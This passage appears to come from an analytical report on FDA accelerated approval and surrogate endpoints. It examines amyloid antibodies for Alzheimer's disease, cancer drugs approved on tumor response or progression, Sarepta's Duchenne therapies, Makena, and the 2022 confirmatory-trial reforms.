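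The evidence from individual patients is weaker. FDA's statisticians found little or no correlation in EMERGE between how much plaque a patient lost and how much that patient declined. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues report modest correlations in EMERGE and none apparent in ENGAGE. The pharmacologists replied that a drug's average effect can be predictable even when individual results vary too much to show it. This is a good point because patients decline at very different speeds and CDR-SB is a coarse scale.

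Even a strong correlation within patients would not prove much. Patients whose scans fell below the amyloid cutoff declined more slowly than the rest, both on aducanumab and on gantenerumab. But the gantenerumab patients who reached the cutoff had started at an earlier stage of the disease, much as the responders in CAST were healthier to begin with.

### Whether the benefit is large enough to matter

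If decline is steady, patients taking lecanemab for 18 months ended up about where placebo patients had been at 13 months on CDR-SB. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which critics say neither families nor doctors would notice. They often cite a threshold of one or two points for a meaningful change, but that threshold describes change in one person, so it isn't a fair test of an average difference between groups. Five months of milder disease would matter a lot to many people. Reasonable patients will disagree about whether it is worth regular infusions, repeated brain scans and a small risk of a fatal bleed.

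A review from Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials, renewed the dispute in April 2026. In *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026) combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants. They called the drugs' effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial" and recommended that research move to other targets. The pooled difference on CDR-SB was 0.12 standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small. Cochrane's summary for patients, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, reports brain swelling in 119 per 1,000 people on the antibodies and 12 per 1,000 on placebo.

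Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that 15 of the 17 trials in the review tested failed or withdrawn drugs (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). They were right that an average including solanezumab, which barely reduces plaque, is weak evidence about lecanemab. The average also can't support the review's conclusion that successful plaque removal brings no meaningful benefit, because many of the patients included did not have their plaque successfully removed. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, another recent pooled analysis, found a modest benefit that came mainly from lecanemab and donanemab.

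Still, the criticism partly applies to the better drugs too. The Cochrane review found differences of only 0.21 to 0.23 standard deviations on the scales of daily function used in the trials of aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab. Donanemab already removes most of the plaque, so a drug that cleared even more could add little benefit by doing so. Treating people earlier might help more, and the AHEAD 3-45 trial is testing lecanemab in people who have plaque but no symptoms.

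### Choosing the surrogate after the result

Amyloid plaque seems to be a weak surrogate rather than a false one. Unlike suppressing extra heartbeats, removing plaque probably does predict a real but small benefit. FDA's standard for accelerated approval doesn't require an estimate of the benefit's size. That might not matter much for a cheap and safe drug, but the size of the benefit determines whether anyone should take a drug that costs $56,000 a year and causes brain swelling in a third of patients.

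The FDA's worse mistake was to rely on plaque when EMERGE and ENGAGE had already measured the clinical decline that plaque was supposed to predict. When a direct measurement is ambiguous, the usual remedy is another trial. Surrogate evidence can reasonably add to the clinical data, but it shouldn't replace them.

Relying on a surrogate after a drug does poorly in clinical trials also selects for the drugs on which the surrogate is wrong. Suppose that 60 of every 100 plaque-clearing drugs slow decline, and that trials detect a benefit for 48 of those 60 and find none for the 40 that don't work. Of the 52 drugs that fail, only 12 work. Plaque clearance therefore correctly predicts a benefit for 60% of all the drugs, but for only 23% of those whose makers now want to rely on it. Aducanumab's odds were better because one of its two trials succeeded. But a company that can win approval on either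 the clinical endpoint or the surrogate gets two chances with every drug, and it needs the surrogate only when the clinical results are poor.

If FDA had named plaque as the basis for accelerated approval in 2015, before the trials began, it could have approved aducanumab on early scans while the trials continued. ENGAGE and EMERGE would have been the confirmatory trials, and FDA would have had to decide whether one success and one failure confirmed the benefit. In the actual review, none of FDA's advisers said yes to a very similar question.

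## Cancer drugs approved on tumor shrinkage and delayed progression

Most accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, infectious diseases accounted for 65% of approvals in the program's first ten years, but cancer accounted for 83% from 2012 to 2021. Nearly all of these cancer drugs were approved because they shrank tumors or slowed their growth. Some prolonged many lives. Others, such as bevacizumab in breast cancer, slowed the disease without a detectable effect on survival, and a few drugs for blood cancers may have shortened lives even though they slowed the cancer.

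### Response rate, progression-free survival and overall survival

*Response rate* is the percentage of patients whose tumors shrink by more than a set amount, usually 30% of their total diameter on a scan. Tumors rarely shrink that much without treatment, so companies often measure response rate in trials where everyone takes the drug. *An overview of cancer drugs approved* reports that about a third of cancer drugs approved from 2006 to 2018 were approved on response rate, and calls the cutoff arbitrary.

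*Progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer grows by a set amount (usually 20%) or spreads, or until the patient dies. Despite the name, it mostly measures tumor growth, because in most trials far more patients have their cancer progress than die before it does. *Overall survival* is how long patients live, whether or not their cancer progresses.

Only overall survival is always a clinical endpoint. Delaying progression matters directly to a patient whose tumor would otherwise cause pain or breathlessness, but scans often show growth before the patient feels anything.

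### How a drug can delay progression without prolonging life

The simplest reason is toxicity. A drug can delay a cancer's progression while killing some patients through infections or heart damage, or leaving others too weak for the next treatment. Progression-free survival counts deaths before progression but not after it, and in a slow-growing cancer the delayed progressions easily outnumber the deaths that count.

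The timing of scans can also distort the result. If patients have a scan every eight weeks, a tumor that crosses the threshold on day 55 counts as progressing on day 56, but one that crosses it on day 57 counts as progressing on day 112. This mostly averages out if both groups follow the same schedule, but not if side effects delay scans in the drug group or if patients who feel unwell leave the trial before anyone records their progression.

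Sometimes the drug does prolong life and the trial fails to detect it. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which shrinks the difference in survival. Even without switching, a gain of a few months is hard to detect in patients who live for years after progression. In 2009 the statisticians Kristine Broglio and Donald Berry simulated trials with strong evidence of delayed progression, in which the drug prolonged life by as much as it delayed progression. The chance of also finding a significant survival benefit was over 90% when patients typically lived two months after progression, but under 20% when they typically lived two years.

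A trial may therefore show no survival benefit either because the drug doesn't extend survival or because the trial couldn't detect the effect. Bevacizumab is a good test case because researchers ran several large trials of it.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks VEGF, a signal that tumors use to grow blood vessels. The E2100 trial tested it in 722 patients with breast cancer that had spread. Adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median survival rose only from 25.2 to 26.7 months, a difference that could be due to chance. FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against the drug in December 2007, but the agency gave it accelerated approval two months later.

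The table compares E2100 with the later trials. Ratios below 1 favor bevacizumab.

| Trial and chemotherapy | Median progression-free survival, without and with bevacizumab | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 5.9 and 11.8 months | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| AVADO, docetaxel (higher dose of bevacizumab) | 8.2 and 10.1 months | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 5.7 and 8.6 months | 0.69 | 0.85 |
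| RIBBON-1, a taxane or anthracycline | 8.0 and 9.2 months | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| RIBBON-2, several drugs, after earlier treatment | 5.1 and 7.2 months | 0.78 | 0.90 |

All the comparisons in the table found a statistically significant delay in progression, although some accounts say that the later trials found none. The delay in the later trials was one to three months instead of six. None of the comparisons found a significant survival benefit. When researchers pooled the trials of bevacizumab as a first treatment, with 2,447 patients, median survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 26.4 months without it (hazard ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.08). Switching may have hidden a small benefit, but a large one is very unlikely.

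The manufacturer, Genentech, argued that bevacizumab worked better with paclitaxel than with the other drugs, and asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial. European regulators kept the paclitaxel combination approved. FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 against the breast cancer approval in 2010 and 6 to 0 against it after a public hearing in 2011. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval that November, citing risks that included severe bleeding, heart failure and holes in the gut.

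A later trial, MERiDiAN, tested Genentech's argument by comparing paclitaxel plus bevacizumab with paclitaxel plus placebo. Bevacizumab delayed progression by 2.2 months, so the choice of chemotherapy probably doesn't explain the large effect in E2100. Doctors and patients in E2100 knew who was taking the drug, which probably contributed, as did luck. When a regulator approves a drug because one trial found an unusually large effect, later trials will usually find a smaller one.

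FDA was more lenient about the same drug in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In the confirmatory trial, bevacizumab extended median progression-free survival from 1.5 to 4.2 months but didn't significantly prolong life. FDA still granted regular approval in 2017. More patients on the drug could stop taking steroids, which is a real benefit. But bevacizumab also makes blood vessels less leaky, so less of the dye used in scans enters a brain tumor, and the tumor can look smaller without having shrunk.

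### PI3K inhibitors and venetoclax in blood cancers

Many cancers of the immune system's B cells depend on an enzyme called PI3K-delta. Between 2014 and 2021, FDA approved four drugs that block it, including several for lymphomas based on response rate alone. Healthy immune cells use the enzyme too, so the drugs can cause serious infections and make the immune system attack the gut, lungs or liver.

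The first, idelalisib, initially seemed to save lives. In a trial of 220 frail patients with relapsed chronic lymphocytic leukemia, 92% of those who took it with the antibody rituximab were alive after a year, compared with 80% on rituximab alone. Its maker, Gilead, then tested it in patients at earlier stages of leukemia or lymphoma. In 2016 the company stopped those trials because too many patients were dying, many from infections. Across three of them, 7.4% of patients on idelalisib had died, compared with 3.5% of those not taking it. These patients had less to gain from the drug than the frail patients in the first trial, and it was just as toxic.

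Two later PI3K inhibitors delayed progression in large leukemia trials, but death rates tended to be higher among patients who received them. The table also includes BELLINI, a trial of venetoclax in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Venetoclax works differently from PI3K inhibitors, by blocking a protein that protects cells from death.

| Drug and trial | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death |
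|---|---|---|
| Duvelisib, DUO | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| Umbralisib with ublituximab, UNITY-CLL | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Venetoclax added to standard drugs, BELLINI | 0.58 | 1.19 |

Each of these survival results is inconclusive on its own. The confidence interval for duvelisib runs from 0.79 to 1.51, and more than half of the comparison group later switched to duvelisib. Umbralisib's maker pointed out that the ratio fell to 1.04 when deaths from COVID-19 were excluded, but this is a weak defense because the drug may make infections more dangerous. A fourth PI3K inhibitor, copanlisib, delayed progression without any sign of worse survival. But none of the three trials in the table showed a survival benefit, even though the drugs nearly halved the rate of progression.

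The evidence of harm in BELLINI was strongest early on. *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, an account of a workshop that the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) held with FDA, describes an interim analysis with significantly more deaths on venetoclax, after which FDA suspended enrollment. Patients on the drug had responded more often and were less likely to have detectable cancer left, so all three early measures favored venetoclax even though more patients on it died. The ratio of 1.19 that McIntyre (2024) reports in *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* comes from longer follow-up.

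In April 2022 FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that FDA should require randomized trials for future PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers. By the end of 2023 companies had given up the accelerated approvals of all four drugs. FDA also suspected that companies had set the doses too high. A higher dose can produce a higher response rate in a short trial, while the infections and immune damage build up over months.

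### How many accelerated approvals were confirmed

Liu and Kesselheim, in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, studied 129 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to July 2023. FDA had converted 48 to regular approval, companies or FDA had withdrawn 18, and the other 63 remained accelerated approvals.

The 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 are more informative because each had at least five years of follow-up. For 20 of them (43%), there was evidence that the drug lengthened life or improved its quality. FDA had converted another nine to regular approval based on surrogate endpoints, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were unresolved. McIntyre's breakdown implies that only seven of the 20 had evidence of both benefits.

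Of the 48 conversions, 21 were based on progression-free survival, 19 on overall survival, and seven on response rate, all seven since 2021. The remaining one went ahead despite a negative confirmatory trial. McIntyre describes how the lung cancer drug capmatinib received accelerated approval based on response rate in 2020 and regular approval on the same measure two years later. In between, the number of patients had grown from 97 to 160, but there was still no comparison group.

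Steve Usdin of BioCentury accused the researchers of "intellectual malpractice" for treating missing survival data as a sign that drugs don't work. He was right that 43% is not a success rate, because some of the other drugs may well prolong life, and the 43% does not include two leukemia drugs approved on measures that reliably predict survival. But five years after a drug's approval, patients taking it could reasonably expect someone to have found out whether it helps.

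Regular approvals based on surrogates are harder to judge, because companies usually did not have to check whether patients lived longer. Al-Faruque reported that most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were of this kind and extended existing drugs to new uses.

### Imatinib, pembrolizumab and the life-years gained

Imatinib is probably the best argument for approving cancer drugs early. In chronic myeloid leukemia, an abnormal chromosome produces an overactive enzyme that drives the disease, and imatinib blocks that enzyme. FDA approved it in 2001 because the abnormal cells disappeared from many patients' blood and bone marrow. The disease used to kill most patients within several years, but in the main trial of imatinib as a first treatment, 83% of patients who started on it were alive ten years later. McIntyre notes that FDA now accepts these measures of response in blood and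 bone marrow for regular approval. Like viral load in HIV, they track the cause of the disease.

Pembrolizumab, which releases a brake on immune cells, received accelerated approval for lung cancer in 2015 based on response rate. In a later trial in patients whose tumors had high levels of the protein PD-L1, 32% of those who started on pembrolizumab were alive after five years, compared with 16% of those who started on chemotherapy. The gap appeared even though about two-thirds of the chemotherapy group later received pembrolizumab or a similar drug, so switching doesn't always hide a large benefit.

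Progression would have been a poor guide to pembrolizumab's effect on survival. In another lung cancer trial, median progression-free survival was about four months on both pembrolizumab and chemotherapy, but the death rate was 29% lower on the standard dose of pembrolizumab. A minority of patients benefit for years, which a median doesn't show. In myeloma, according to McIntyre, two trials of the drug stopped early because more patients died with it (hazard ratios 1.61 and 2.06), although progression did not clearly differ between the groups.

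Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, used Medicare data on 90 approvals granted from 2012 to 2020 to estimate that early access gave about 179,000 patients a total of 76,000 extra years of life. That is about five months per patient, somewhat more than the per-patient gain in the estimate of 263,000 life-years that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite.

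Three of the 90 approvals, for nivolumab in melanoma and for pembrolizumab and pemetrexed in lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the years of life gained, while the other 87 together added about 24,000 years. Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use in which it had been shown to prolong survival, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Medicare's extra spending per year of life gained was $263,000 overall, ranging from $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer.

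These figures depend on a model in which Naci and colleagues fitted a simple curve to median survival. The model probably undercounts patients who live for many years on immunotherapy, and the count stops in 2022. On the other hand, Medicare patients are often older and sicker than the trial patients whose results went into the model. Accelerated approval still seems very likely to have improved cancer patients' survival on balance, mainly through a handful of excellent drugs.

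### Cancers in which progression predicts survival

In advanced colorectal cancer, delaying progression has been a fairly good sign that a drug prolongs life. In a 2007 analysis of trials of older chemotherapy, Marc Buyse and colleagues found a trial-level correlation of 0.99 between effects on progression and effects on survival, or 0.74 without one influential trial. Bevacizumab fit this pattern in the trial that led to its approval for colorectal cancer, delaying progression by 4.4 months and extending survival by 4.7 months.

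The link has since weakened. In 22 more recent trials with over 16,000 patients, Qian Shi and colleagues (2015) found that effects on progression explained only about half of the variation in effects on survival. Because patients now have more treatments to try after the first one fails, the first has less influence on how long they live, and a surrogate that was valid for older drugs can become less reliable for newer ones.

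The link is similarly weak in myeloma. McIntyre cites an analysis in which effects on progression explained 43% of the variation in survival, or 58% in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Companies have therefore turned to an even earlier measure, *minimal residual disease*, the cancer cells that only very sensitive tests can find. Patients without detectable residual disease live longer, but an FDA analysis found no trial-level association between a treatment's effect on residual disease and its effect on survival. FDA's advisers nevertheless supported the measure in 2024, and the agency accepts it for accelerated approval. Their position is defensible because few patients had died in the trials, so a real association would have been hard to detect. Many patients also now live eight to ten years, so waiting for survival data could delay a good drug by most of a decade.

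### Current FDA practice and the rejection of ivonescimab

FDA has become more insistent on survival data. In draft guidance from August 2025, it asks companies to assess overall survival in all randomized cancer trials, at least to check for harm, even when another endpoint decides whether the trial succeeds. Nicole Gormley, an FDA official, made the same point at the AACR workshop, using BELLINI as the example, and said that very few cancer endpoints are true surrogates for survival. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, FDA now prefers randomized trials for accelerated approval in cancer and allows a single trial to support both the accelerated approval and its later confirmation. Early tumor results can support the first approval while the same patients are followed for survival.

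The agency applied this stricter view to ivonescimab in November 2026. The drug is an antibody that blocks VEGF, as bevacizumab does, and PD-1, the immune brake that pembrolizumab blocks. Summit Therapeutics sought approval for patients whose lung cancer had a mutation in the EGFR gene and had progressed after a targeted drug. In the HARMONi trial, all patients received chemotherapy and half also received ivonescimab.

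The table lists HARMONi alongside three trials that compared ivonescimab with existing immunotherapies in other groups of lung cancer patients. Each pair of medians lists ivonescimab first.

| Trial | Median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Median survival | Hazard ratio, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONi | 6.8 and 4.4 months | 0.52 | 16.8 and 14.0 months | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |
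| HARMONi-2 | 11.1 and 5.8 months | 0.51 | 30.8 and 22.6 months | 0.73 (0.57–0.95) |
| HARMONi-6 | 11.1 and 6.9 months | 0.60 | 27.9 and 23.7 months | 0.66 |
| HARMONi-3, squamous cancers | 4.0 months longer | 0.70 | not yet reported | favorable trend |

HARMONi narrowly missed statistical significance on survival (p = 0.057). FDA had warned Summit that it would need a statistically significant survival result, but the company applied anyway, as Bloomberg Law's *Summit Seeks Cancer Drug’s Approval Despite US Regulator Warning* (2025) reported. Summit later announced an analysis with longer follow-up that found a hazard ratio of 0.76 (nominal p = 0.015), but FDA still rejected the application. Summit said the agency had concluded that delayed progression alone did not show that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, according to EconoTimes' *Summit Says FDA Rejected Ivonescimab Application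 Over Survival Evidence* (2026).

Ivonescimab probably prolongs these patients' lives. The 2.8-month survival gain in HARMONi was slightly larger than the delay in progression, but it was harder to detect because it was small compared with the 14 months that patients lived without the drug. The results reported in The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026) and those of HARMONi-6 make a real benefit more plausible, although those patients had different kinds of lung cancer.

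There is still a good case for the refusal. A company that can keep analyzing survival until the result becomes significant will succeed too often by chance, and FDA had set its condition in advance. FDA fell back on a surrogate when aducanumab's clinical results were ambiguous, but it declined to do so this time. The refusal delays a drug that may well work for patients with few alternatives.

FDA may soon have to decide on similar evidence again. Two weeks after the rejection, Summit announced that ivonescimab had delayed progression in HARMONi-3, its trial comparing the drug with pembrolizumab. OncLive's *Ivonescimab Plus Chemo Meets PFS End Point in First-Line Squamous NSCLC* (2026) reports that serious treatment-related side effects were more common with ivonescimab (30.6% versus 23.1%) and that follow-up for survival continues.

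## Duchenne muscular dystrophy and preterm birth: confirmation that came late or failed

Accelerated approval relies on a later trial to show whether the drug helps patients, but some of these trials take a decade. Sarepta Therapeutics, a US company, has won approval for four products for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because they raised the level of a muscle protein. None has yet met the main goal of a confirmatory trial. Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for twelve years, including four after a large trial found no benefit.

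### Dystrophin

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscle cells make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects the cell from damage when the muscle contracts. Fat and scar tissue gradually replace the damaged muscle. The boys usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and most die of heart or breathing failure before they are 40.

Dystrophin seemed a sensible surrogate because its absence causes Duchenne. People with a milder condition, Becker muscular dystrophy, make a shortened dystrophin that partly works, typically at 10–50% of the normal level. A drug that gave boys with Duchenne the same protein might therefore make their disease more like Becker.

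Sarepta's first drug, eteplirsen, is designed to help cells make dystrophin through *exon skipping*. Cells read the dystrophin gene in segments called exons, and in many boys with Duchenne, a missing exon makes the exons after it unreadable. Eteplirsen makes the cell skip exon 51 as well, so that it can read the rest and produce a shortened dystrophin. About 13% of boys with Duchenne have mutations that this could correct.

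### How much dystrophin eteplirsen produced

Sarepta first tested eteplirsen in 12 boys, and a 2013 paper reported a remarkable increase in muscle fibers containing dystrophin. But the method counted a fiber as positive if it contained any dystrophin at all. When FDA had three pathologists re-read the images without knowing which boys had received the drug, most of the increase disappeared. Ellis Unger, who headed the FDA office reviewing eteplirsen, describes these problems in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016). Sarepta later changed its staining method, and the new method detected less than a tenth as many positive fibers in the same pre-treatment tissue.

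On a different test, which measures the amount of protein, the boys averaged 0.93% of the normal dystrophin level after about three and a half years on the drug. It was unclear how much of this dystrophin they had before treatment, because only three boys had usable samples from that time.

FDA then asked Sarepta to analyze muscle samples from another study. Janet Woodcock, the head of FDA's drug center, wrote that the agency expected to approve eteplirsen within four business days if the samples showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. In the 12 boys with usable results, dystrophin rose by an average of about 0.3% of the normal level over 48 weeks, and only one boy gained more than 1%.

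### The dispute inside FDA

Woodcock decided to approve the drug against the unanimous view of the review team, and Unger appealed to the FDA commissioner. Woodcock and Unger agreed that dystrophin was an appropriate surrogate and that eteplirsen raised it by a statistically significant amount. They disagreed about whether such a small increase was "reasonably likely" to help patients, a phrase that FDA's rules don't define.

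Unger argued that the increase was far too small for a structural protein. Duchenne experts had suggested about 10% of normal as the minimum for a measurable benefit, and in one study of Becker patients, all four with less than 10% had weak muscles and early symptoms. The boys' walking ability also didn't correspond to their dystrophin levels. Of the five who had best kept up their walking distance, two had the highest dystrophin levels in the study and three had almost none. Unger also thought it unethical to sell a dose that was probably too low for a fatal disease, and feared that approval would show companies that political pressure works.

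Woodcock replied that nobody could know the threshold, because no drug had ever raised dystrophin before. She thought even a small increase might keep a boy walking for another six months or a year, which would matter greatly to him even if his disease did not become Becker's. She also found that boys with more dystrophin had declined more slowly on a broader test of movement, although Unger objected that one patient accounted for most of that correlation. Woodcock thought FDA worried too much about approving drugs that don't work and too little about rejecting drugs that do, since rejecting a drug that works harms patients.

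Some of the reasons for approving eteplirsen had little to do with dystrophin. Luciana Borio, FDA's acting chief scientist, reviewed the agency's handling of the dispute in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). Woodcock told Borio's board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it couldn't afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Reviewers had also met repeatedly with boys and their parents, and one reviewer called the meetings intense and intimidating. FDA's outside advisers had voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, while Duchenne specialists at UCLA wrote to the agency in July 2016 to support it.

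Borio found that Unger had received a fair hearing, but urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science or have independent experts do so. Califf instead deferred to Woodcock, according to the trade news site BioPharma Dive, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

Unger made the stronger scientific argument. Woodcock was right that the threshold was unknown, but that makes any prediction from a 0.3% increase doubtful, including a prediction of benefit. A sensitive test can detect a change in a surrogate that is much too small to matter, so statistical significance alone is a poor standard.

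### Sarepta's later products

The FDA required Sarepta to run a trial to show that eteplirsen preserves movement, and asked for the results by 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that by April 2026 Sarepta had not produced them but was still selling the drug.

Meanwhile, Sarepta won approval for two more exon-skipping drugs, golodirsen (Vyondys 53) and casimersen (Amondys 45). The FDA first refused golodirsen in 2019, partly because of infections and possible kidney damage, and Sarepta appealed. Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Peter Stein, a senior FDA official, granted the appeal but criticized the company for the late eteplirsen trial.

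| Product | First US approval | Dystrophin, as a share of normal | Confirmatory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen | 2016 | rose by about 0.3 points | none by April 2026 |
| Golodirsen | 2019 | rose from 0.1% to 1.0% | no significant benefit (2025) |
| Casimersen | 2021 | rose from 0.9% to 1.7% | no significant benefit (2025) |
| Elevidys (gene therapy) | 2023 | about 50%, in an engineered short form | no significant benefit on main endpoint (2023) |

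The confirmatory trial ESSENCE compared golodirsen and casimersen with a placebo for 96 weeks and measured how fast boys could climb four steps. Sarepta announced in November 2025 that the trial had failed. BriefGlance's *Sarepta Seeks Traditional FDA Approval for DMD Therapies Amid Conflicting Trial Data* gives the difference as 0.06 steps per second (p = 0.309). In an updated analysis that left out data from 23 participants during the COVID-19 pandemic, the difference was 0.12 steps per second (p = 0.050). An analysis that reaches borderline significance only after exclusions is weak support for a drug, even though the pandemic did disrupt trials.

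Sarepta has nevertheless asked FDA to convert both drugs to regular approval, citing ESSENCE and studies of patients in ordinary care. NeurologyLive (2026) reports that FDA accepted the applications and set a target date of February 28, 2027. The article describes the trial as having narrowly missed its main endpoint, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.309.

ESSENCE may have failed because these drugs produced too little dystrophin. Viltolarsen, another company's exon-skipping drug, raised dystrophin to about 6% of normal, but its confirmatory trial also failed, in 2024. Elevidys produced far more protein than any of these drugs.

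### Elevidys

Elevidys is a single infusion of a virus that carries a gene into muscle cells. The full dystrophin gene doesn't fit inside the virus, so Sarepta designed a much shorter version that produces a protein called micro-dystrophin. A high level of micro-dystrophin shows that the gene has reached the muscle and is active there, but not how well the protein works. Evidence from people with Becker muscular dystrophy is less useful here, because their shortened dystrophin differs from micro-dystrophin and is usually much larger.

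In June 2023 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk. A small placebo-controlled trial had already failed to show a significant benefit on movement. The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, enrolled 125 boys aged four to seven and scored them on a 34-point scale of everyday movements. After a year, boys given Elevidys had improved by 2.6 points and those given placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up from the floor.

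In June 2024, FDA granted Elevidys regular approval for boys who can walk, relying on those secondary measures. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, overruled the agency's reviewers. FDA also gave Elevidys accelerated approval for patients who could no longer walk, although EMBARK had not included any.

Elevidys may have a modest benefit. A year is a short time in Duchenne, and boys of this age often still gain skills with or without treatment. But the boys on placebo received Elevidys after the first year, so EMBARK can't provide a longer randomized comparison.

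In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. That July, FDA demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments, bypassing the usual withdrawal procedure. Parents protested, and within about ten days the agency allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. In November it limited the label to those patients and added its most serious type of warning. Sarepta is now testing a protocol meant to make the treatment safer and expected to finish enrolling patients in the test by the end of 2026 (Sarepta, 2026).

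Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that surrogates predict a drug's benefits, not its risks, and that evidence of harm often accumulates faster than evidence of benefit. By the time of their review, nearly 1,000 patients had received Elevidys, at a list price of $3.2 million per patient. Doctors knew the drug could be fatal but still couldn't tell families how much it was likely to help.

### Makena and the PROLONG trial

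Makena is a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone. Women who had already had a premature baby took it as a weekly injection to prevent another. In a US trial of 463 women published in 2003, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in February 2011 based on that result. The agency treated the reduction in births before 37 weeks as an effect on an intermediate clinical endpoint, reasonably likely to predict fewer deaths and serious illnesses among newborns.

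The 55% rate of preterm birth on placebo in the Makena trial was suspiciously high. The researchers had expected about 37% without treatment, the same rate they found in the women who took the drug. Makena could have looked effective because the placebo group's rate was high by chance.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, randomized 1,708 women, two-thirds of them to the drug. Its results came out in 2019.

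| Outcome in PROLONG | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Death or serious illness of the newborn | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Makena failed differently from the heart rhythm drugs, which reliably suppressed extra beats. In PROLONG, it did not reproduce the reduction in early births that had earned its approval, so the trial does not show whether a drug that did delay birth would help babies.

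The manufacturer correctly argued that the women in PROLONG were at lower risk than those in the first trial. Most came from Russia and Ukraine, largely because American doctors already prescribed the drug and few high-risk American women would accept the chance of getting a placebo. But FDA looked for groups of women who benefited, including among the Americans, and found none.

FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer contested the proposal. A second panel voted 14 to 1 against the drug in October 2022, and FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 30 months after proposing to do so.

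### Late trials and the 2022 reform

Confirmatory trials often run late. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that the trials for 35 of them were past their original completion dates. The inspector general also estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on 18 of those 35 drugs.

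Trials become harder to run once a drug is on sale, because patients can get it without risking a placebo. Sponsors also have less reason to hurry, since a good result mostly protects existing sales and a bad one could end them.

In December 2022, after the aducanumab controversy, Congress authorized FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and gives FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

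FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says the agency will generally count a trial as underway if it has started enrolling, has a realistic completion date and is making enough progress to meet it. FDA may require full enrollment before approval if recruitment would be especially difficult afterward.

The guidance also allows exceptions for some rare diseases. In September 2025 FDA approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 known living patients in the US, because it strengthened a thigh muscle. The company had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial, and had planned to fund the trial by selling a voucher it would receive for the approval. An exception is reasonable with so few patients, but it brings back the risk that the trial will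 never finish.

Withdrawals have become more common. FDA's cancer program had six between 1999 and 2021 and has had 25 since, most of them voluntary. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal of a cancer approval fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the average doesn't yet include recent approvals that will take many years to resolve.

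Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals. Bevacizumab's took 11 months and Makena's took 30. The third drug, Pepaxto, treated multiple myeloma and was the first to go through the new procedure. FDA withdrew it in February 2024, seven months after proposing to do so. In its confirmatory trial, Pepaxto had delayed progression, but slightly more patients had died on it (hazard ratio 1.10, 0.85 to 1.44). FDA had warned about those deaths in July 2021, more than two and a half years before the withdrawal. The manufacturer had stopped selling the drug in the US in the meantime.

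The new procedure also has no effect when FDA chooses to wait. Ocaliva, a liver drug with accelerated approval since 2016, failed to reduce deaths or liver transplants in its confirmatory trial. FDA's advisers rejected the evidence in 2024, but the drug stayed on sale until 2025, when the agency found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer to withdraw it.

### What companies are rewarded for while they wait

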